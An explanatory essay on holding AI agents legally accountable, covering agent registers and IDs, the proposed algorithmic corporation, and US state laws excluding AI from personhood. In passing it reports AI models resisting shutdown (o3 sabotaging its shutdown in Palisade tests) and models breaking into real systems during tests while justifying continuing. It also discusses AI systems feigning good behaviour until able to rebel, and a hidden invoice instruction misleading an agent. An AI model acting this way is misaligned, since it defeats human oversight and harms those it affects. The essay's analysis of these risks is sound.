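If a company fails to pay, its creditor can find its legal name and address in a company register and take it to court. Someone harmed by an unknown agent may not know whom to sue, even if the law clearly makes the agent's deployer liable. A register of agents could identify the deployer. Unlike proposals to register agents as a kind of corporation, this would not require making them legal persons.

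A government could require banks, marketplaces and public services to check the register before dealing with an agent, so that it wouldn't have to find every unregistered agent itself. An agent that only reads public web pages could avoid these checks, but avoiding them would be harder for one that has to open an account or move money.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a particular session, and making relevant information available to those who deal with it. For the invoice agent, this information could include its deployer, any safety certificates, and a contact who can shut it down. They think IDs are most worthwhile for systems that could have a large impact, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting people.

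In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues describe IDs as one part of a wider set of shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents themselves, which would have three functions. IDs link actions to agents and their users. Separate communication channels for agents could shape how they interact, and incident reports and ways to reverse transactions could help detect and undo harmful actions.

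These systems matter most for failures that no single organisation can see. Suppose the olive oil supplier has an agent that warns customers of a shortage whenever orders rise by 10 percent. Fifty buyers use purchasing agents that may each order up to 20 percent extra after such a warning. One busy week triggers a warning. The agents order more, which triggers another warning, and the extra orders soon cause a real shortage.

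Every agent has stayed within its mandate. The wholesaler's records show a sensible response to a warning, and the supplier's show strong demand. If each order carried the agent's ID and a reference to the message that prompted the order, the supplier could see that most of the new demand was a reaction to its own warnings. An incident-reporting system could then alert other suppliers that use the same software. A register that only listed the agents' owners would not reveal the cause.

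### Objections to making agents identify themselves

Identification could reduce privacy. If Ben's personal agent showed the same identifying code to his doctor, his bank and a job site, they could combine their records and learn far more about him than he told any of them. The agent could instead use a different code for each service, and the register's operator could reveal that the codes belong to the same agent only under a court order. But services would then find it harder to warn one another about a dangerous agent.

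Another problem is that agents are easy to copy. A thousand copies of an agent could use the same code and key, so a limit of one registered agent per person wouldn't limit how many are running. If one copy misbehaved, a service might have to block them all. Giving each copy its own ID would help if a trusted system issued the ID when the copy started and kept the key where nobody could copy it. This would be harder to arrange for agents that people run on their own computers.

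A fraudster could also make a false declaration, either by paying someone else to register their agent or by presenting it as a human visitor. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the planned register could prove. Even an honest entry shows only that a person registered a code. To show that this person authorised a particular payment, the agent would need something like the wholesaler's task token, which links a person, an agent and a job, and outsiders would have to be able to check it.

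These three problems have at least partial technical solutions. It is harder to stop companies from excluding competitors, because that depends on who decides which agents to admit. Amazon could use reliable identification to block harmful agents, but also to block every shopping agent that might send customers elsewhere. A payment network that keeps a list of approved agents could favour providers it works with.

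Russia is an example of how such interests can affect the rules. Its economy ministry has proposed that the government set rules for identifying an agent, its operator and the person it acts for when the agent makes deals. The internet company Yandex is helping to draft the wider strategy that contains this proposal. Yandex and Sber could benefit most because both already have their own marketplaces and AI models, according to a *Vedomosti* report cited by Kommersant.

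Open schemes such as Web Bot Auth reduce this risk because any provider can publish a key without permission from a marketplace or payment network. But a website can still refuse an agent that has identified itself. A legislature that requires agents to identify themselves could also require dominant marketplaces to give a reason for refusing one, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Without such a rule, providers like Perplexity would have a reason to hide their agents.

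## Whether an agent itself could be made to answer in law

A website or a register can at best link an agent to someone who answers for it. Some legal scholars also want courts to be able to sanction the agent itself, for example by taking money it controls.

Courts normally impose sanctions on a legal person, meaning something that can have legal rights or duties. Legal persons need not be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) gives companies, ships and municipalities as examples. But no court or government has recognised an AI system as a legal person, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The government never released any documents, so this was probably a publicity stunt. The Ninth Circuit took the usual view when it called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person".

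In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a way to change this. Their case is practical and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or can suffer, though either could be a separate reason to give it rights.

### The argument for sanctioning agents

Their argument has four steps:

1. The law has to connect each act of an AI system to a human who might be responsible for it. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers.
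2. Holding that human liable is not always enough. The person may be abroad or bankrupt. Even a careful and solvent deployer can't predict or check every decision, and an agent that needed constant checking would hardly be worth using.
3. Agents respond to incentives. They pursue goals, and they try another route when one becomes slow or expensive. A fine would make breaking the law a more expensive route.
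4. A sanction has to reach the agent that did wrong. The law therefore needs to know which AI programs act together as one lasting agent with consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identity.

The argument for the second step is a comparison with employees. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the employer may be liable for careless hiring or supervision. But a careful employer might have had no way to prevent the attack, whereas the assistant could have chosen not to commit it. The law therefore needs to be able to punish the assistant too.

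They illustrate the fourth step with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame while Betty keeps doing wrong. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and the only way to distinguish the cases is to know what the twins want.

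AI agents make this much harder. A single job may involve seventeen copies of one model and several models from other companies, some of which exist for only a few minutes. Developers can replace a model's parts until little of the original remains. Nobody can reliably determine a model's goals by examining its internal workings, and two copies that behave alike may have different goals.

The third step has the weakest evidence. Agents clearly adapt to practical obstacles, and Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that they say shows language models responding to changes in legal penalties. But a model that weighs a penalty in a simulation may overlook a real one, or not believe it is real. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, they interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A fine would hardly deter an agent that thinks it is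 in a simulation. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which favours keeping the option open, acknowledges that researchers still need to find out whether legal incentives would influence AI systems.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI programs run. Suppose the person who owns the food wholesaler sets one up for the invoice agent:

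1. The owner registers the A-corp under their own name and puts $50,000 into it.
2. One AI program becomes the manager. It receives a private key, which it uses to sign for the A-corp.
3. The manager gives other programs tokens with limited powers. One program may only read invoices, while another may pay up to $2,000 at a time until Friday.
4. When a program wants to act, it presents its token. The bank or supplier checks the signature against a public register, which can also list what the token permits.
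5. If the token is valid and covers the act, the act legally belongs to the A-corp. The A-corp can't argue later that a program went beyond its job, because the law doesn't recognise the separate programs.

The A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owner would normally have limited liability, meaning they could lose no more than the money in the A-corp.

This system could have prevented the dispute over the olive oil contract. The supplier's software would have checked the agent's token, found that the agent had no power to accept contracts and rejected the acceptance, so the supplier would not have turned away its other buyer. But this benefit comes from the public record of permissions, and the wholesaler could publish a similar record without creating a new kind of legal person.

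The A-corp's money is meant to solve the harder problem of thick identity. An agent needs computing power, and usually other resources, to pursue any goal. A manager that depends on the A-corp's $50,000 therefore has reason to share full control only with programs that have the same goals. It can hire other programs for narrow tasks, much as a company hires staff who don't share its founders' ambitions.

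Managers will sometimes misjudge other programs. If a manager gives its key to a program with different goals, that program may spend the A-corp's money on something else, and the A-corp will no longer be able to pay for its computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect such A-corps to die out and those with consistent goals to survive. Courts could then sanction an A-corp without finding out each program's goals.

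This is a prediction from economic theory, since nobody has yet run an A-corp. It also relies partly on bad A-corps failing, and their customers and neighbours may suffer losses before that happens.

### Fifty copies with one certificate

Suppose the manager makes 50 copies of itself and lets them all sign with the same key. One copy takes confidential price data from a supplier's computer, and a court orders the A-corp to pay $20,000.

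Thin identity works well here. The supplier only has to show that someone used the A-corp's key, and can then look up the owner in the register. It doesn't matter which copy took the data or whether that copy still exists.

Whether the penalty deters the copies depends on what they want. If they all share one goal, each will treat the $20,000 as a loss to that goal. But if each copy cares only about its own task, and the 50 copies would otherwise share the money equally, the penalty costs each copy only $400. A copy that values finishing its task at $1,000 will still take the data, even though the group loses $20,000.

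Arbel and colleagues expect a sensible manager to prevent this by giving each copy a limited token instead of the full key. The tokens would also leave a record of which token authorised each act. If the manager shares the key anyway, they expect the A-corp to lose its money and close. Their solution therefore depends on the kind of access control that a careful deployer should already have.

Closing an A-corp might also not count as a loss to the model that ran it, since other copies may be running elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. If so, closing one A-corp might matter little to a model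 with a thousand others.

### An owner who takes out the money

Suppose instead that the A-corp does well, and its owner withdraws $49,000 of the $50,000. The agent then causes a supplier to lose $20,000. The supplier wins in court but can collect only $1,000 from the A-corp.

The agent also has little to lose. If it can lose at most $1,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that a victim will sue and win, the expected penalty is at most $250, however much harm the agent does. An agent that responded perfectly to incentives would break the law whenever it valued the result at more than the expected penalty.

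The supplier could ask the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means making the owner pay despite limited liability. Courts can do this when an owner has put too little money into a company, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be especially strict with A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if it proves necessary. An owner who ordered the harmful act, or who negligently created the AI that caused it, would be liable even without veil-piercing.

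But the supplier would have to win that argument as well as the original case. Today it could sue the wholesaler directly and, if it won, collect the full $20,000 from the wholesaler's assets. So for ordinary business agents, an A-corp with limited liability could weaken human accountability. A law requiring minimum capital or insurance would protect the supplier better than a promise that courts will be strict.

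An owner can also weaken the incentive by covering the agent's losses. If the wholesaler's owner replaces the $20,000 after every judgment, the agent has as much money as before. The owner bears the whole penalty, so the law would be influencing a human, as it already can.

### Objections about motives, deception and power

Critics may object that Arbel and colleagues treat software as if it had human feelings, since penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, and that an agent can avoid a penalised action without feeling anything. This answers the philosophical objection, but researchers would still have to show that agents do avoid penalised actions.

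Another objection is that a dangerous AI system might behave well until it had enough money and power to stop obeying, and that an A-corp could help it gain them. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts could monitor and seize those held in an A-corp. An agent that can build up assets legally also has less to gain from rebelling, and other A-corps would have reason to protect the legal system they profit from.

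These replies are most persuasive for agents that need the legal economy. Seizing assets won't stop an agent that can steal computing power or has already moved its money beyond the court's reach. Other A-corps might also join a rebellion if they run on the same model.

A-corps could also accumulate so much wealth that people lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI will produce large profits anyway, and that without A-corps these may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. Voters could also bar them from critical sectors or limit their size. But these measures assume that voters would stay in charge, and very rich A-corps might influence elections and regulators, as rich companies already do.

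### Keeping legal duties with people

The law professor Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as a leading proponent of the opposing view, holds that the question for law is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI causes benefits or injuries. Balkin and Ian Ayres develop this view in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), arguing that AI agents lack the kind of intentions that legal rules often require, so courts should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design and use these agents.

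Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest how courts could do this when an agent acts with little supervision. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user never asked for any copying. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three things as indirect evidence of human fault:

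- what goals the agent pursued, in place of intent
- what it could predict, in place of foresight
- what safeguards it had, in place of reasonable care

The court would then work out how developers, deployers, users and agents influenced one another, and divide the blame among the humans. For the olive oil contract, the court might ask whether the vendor had built the agent to accept offers and why the wholesaler let the agent write its own emails.

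Mukherjee and Chang also point to Roman law, which made masters answer for business done by enslaved people, who were not legal persons. A master could give an enslaved person a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. He was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but his liability for other deals was usually limited to the value of the fund. Under this rule, a wholesaler whose invoice agent managed a $50,000 fund would owe the full $36,000 for an olive oil contract it had ordered. If the agent made the contract on its own while managing the fund, the wholesaler would owe only what the fund could cover. A legislature could therefore set aside money for an agent's debts without making the agent a legal person. The comparison is limited because enslaved people were human beings who could suffer and fear punishment.

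Arbel and colleagues prefer the comparison with companies, which can own property and pay fines even though they have no minds. But people run ordinary companies, and the AI Frontiers article notes that a penalty deters a company because its managers fear prison or lawsuits and its shareholders get angry. A penalty would deter an A-corp only if its AI managers themselves cared about the loss.

Balkin and Ayres's approach works well for the wholesaler, because suppliers know who it is and it can probably pay. It works less well if a careful deployer's agent causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, though strict liability would still compensate the victim. The remaining advantage of an A-corp would be its influence on the agent's own choices, but this advantage has the least evidence to support it.

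*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives reasons for caution about both approaches. It considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. The user may not know what the agent is doing, how much discretion it has or whether it is acting loyally. Economists and lawyers have long studied these problems between human principals and the people who act for them, and agency law describes the problems well.

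The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and punish breaches. Kolt warns that these might fail with AI agents, because people can't interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale. It is harder to expect deployers to prevent every harm if monitoring fails, and fining an A-corp is no solution if incentives fail. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable, which is closer to traceability than to punishment.

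### Agents with duties but no rights

A different proposal is to give agents legal duties and design them to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes roles should refuse illegal orders, even from their own principals. These duties would not necessarily come with rights, so an agent could have a duty not to commit fraud without being able to own a bank account.

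If the wholesaler's finance director told a law-following agent to pay a bribe and record it as a delivery charge, the agent would refuse because its developer had trained it to. An A-corp might refuse only if it expected a large enough penalty. The law-following agent therefore needs no assets to lose, and its owner couldn't weaken its incentives by withdrawing money.

However, training can fail. An agent might misunderstand the law, or a hidden instruction in an invoice might lead it to treat an illegal payment as legal. Someone also has to decide which laws it must follow when countries' laws conflict. If it breaks its duty, the practical response would be to restrict or retrain it and pursue the people responsible, much as a company would after any other failure.

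The two proposals could work together, since an A-corp could employ law-following agents. But a legislature could require developers to train agents to obey important laws without deciding whether any agent should own property.

### Four states that exclude AI from personhood

Several US states have instead moved against AI personhood. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and says four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. It treats all four as bans on AI personhood, but their wording differs.

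| State | What the law does | Likely effect on an A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Says AI "shall not be granted personhood", but preserves legal entities recognised before 1 July 2022 | Uncertain, because an A-corp would be a new kind of entity |
| North Dakota (2023) | Defines "person" for interpreting state law | No outright ban on granting personhood |
| Utah (2024) | Bars courts, agencies and lawmakers from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI | The AI managers couldn't be persons, but the company might be |
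| Tennessee (2026) | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | The company could probably still be a person |

Idaho's law was mainly about animals and nature. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told the state Senate that farmers feared legal rights for animals. She also spoke of a planned brothel in Texas whose robots would get workers' rights. Nichols acknowledged that nobody was campaigning for such rights in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". The sponsor in Utah, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". Liebman, who studied the debates in both states, finds that sponsors relied on dubious examples to create alarm.

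AI was more central in the other two states. North Dakota's law arose from fears that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). The law's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) that AI had expanded in the past year in ways nobody could have predicted. Liebman notes that the original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI and even corporations, but lawmakers replaced the prohibition with a definition.

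The sponsors of Tennessee's bill were worried about chatbots running for office, AI chief executives and suicides among people attached to AI companions, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). One sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, also wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". The original bill defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate narrowed it to cover only what the word "person" excludes, as LegiList's *SB 837* shows. It passed by large majorities and became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

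A more practical reason for such laws is to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma, which the state's House passed by 94 votes to 2, wanted to prevent companies from shifting accidents "onto the AI". This is a reasonable concern, but California deals with it more narrowly by banning the defence that AI acted autonomously. An A-corp would raise the same concern if its limited liability protected the people who profit from it.

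Critics think the legislatures acted too soon. Tony Rost, who leads the organisation The Harder Problem, objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review) that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science. Rost would let a ban stand for ten years and then make legislators vote again. Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws conflict with the main theories of legal personhood, under which almost anything can be a person if the law gives it rights and duties. Both states deny personhood to AI but keep it for companies, which are also not human.

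The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in court in January 2025. Rost describes the case as pending, but Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed it in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

### Whether these laws would block an A-corp

The text of the four laws probably wouldn't stop humans from owning a company that AI programs run. In an A-corp, the company is the legal person, and the programs inside it have no legal status. According to AI Frontiers, the laws also leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Tennessee, like Wyoming, already recognises some organisations that govern themselves through an algorithm.

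A court might still decide that an A-corp amounts to AI personhood. Utah's law makes this argument easier because it defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of a person, whether human or not. That definition could also be a problem for O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal if a court treated legal duties for agents as a form of personhood. In Tennessee, an opponent could point out that lawmakers worried about AI chief executives, although the final text doesn't mention them.

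Idaho's exception for existing entities is hard to interpret. If it protects every kind of company that Idaho recognised before July 2022, an ordinary corporation could form today and hand its decisions to AI. An A-corp would need a new statute, so the exception wouldn't cover it. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of corporations operated through AI.

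Ordinary company law may be a bigger obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, so AI programs couldn't formally make up the board. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further than the four existing laws by barring AI from owning property or holding corporate office. A ban on holding office could prevent AI programs from managing an A-corp even if humans owned it.

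### Who could require A-corps

Only a legislature could introduce the whole system. A court might recognise a new kind of legal person, but it couldn't set up a national register or order every bank to check it. For now, laws that exclude AI from personhood mainly restrain judges, since a legislature can repeal or amend its own law.

In the United States, a single state could create A-corps by extending its company register. Other states usually recognise companies created elsewhere, but they can limit what those companies do within their borders. An A-corp from one state might therefore face restrictions in Utah. Congress could avoid this by creating a national register. Arbel and colleagues see advantages in that, but they don't argue for moving company registration to the federal level. Agents that trade abroad would also need other countries to recognise their A-corps, which could take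 much longer.

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand A-corps without any legal requirement. A supplier about to extend credit would want to know who owns the agent and how much money stands behind it. But they think voluntary adoption would leave four gaps:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its registration.
- An agent that wants to avoid responsibility can present false credentials.
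- Someone buying illegal goods or laundering money may prefer an agent that nobody can trace.
- A business may avoid checking because checks cost money and it can't be blamed for what it doesn't know.

The proposed law would therefore require agents that take significant economic actions to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to verify an agent's credentials before dealing with it. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. People acting for themselves would not have to show any new identification. The person behind an agent could stay anonymous to the other party in ordinary transactions, as long as investigators could identify them.

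Such a rule would be expensive if it covered every agent, even one that only buys train tickets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a legislature could start with finance, health care and critical infrastructure, or with uses such as driving, where an agent can injure people who never agreed to deal with it.
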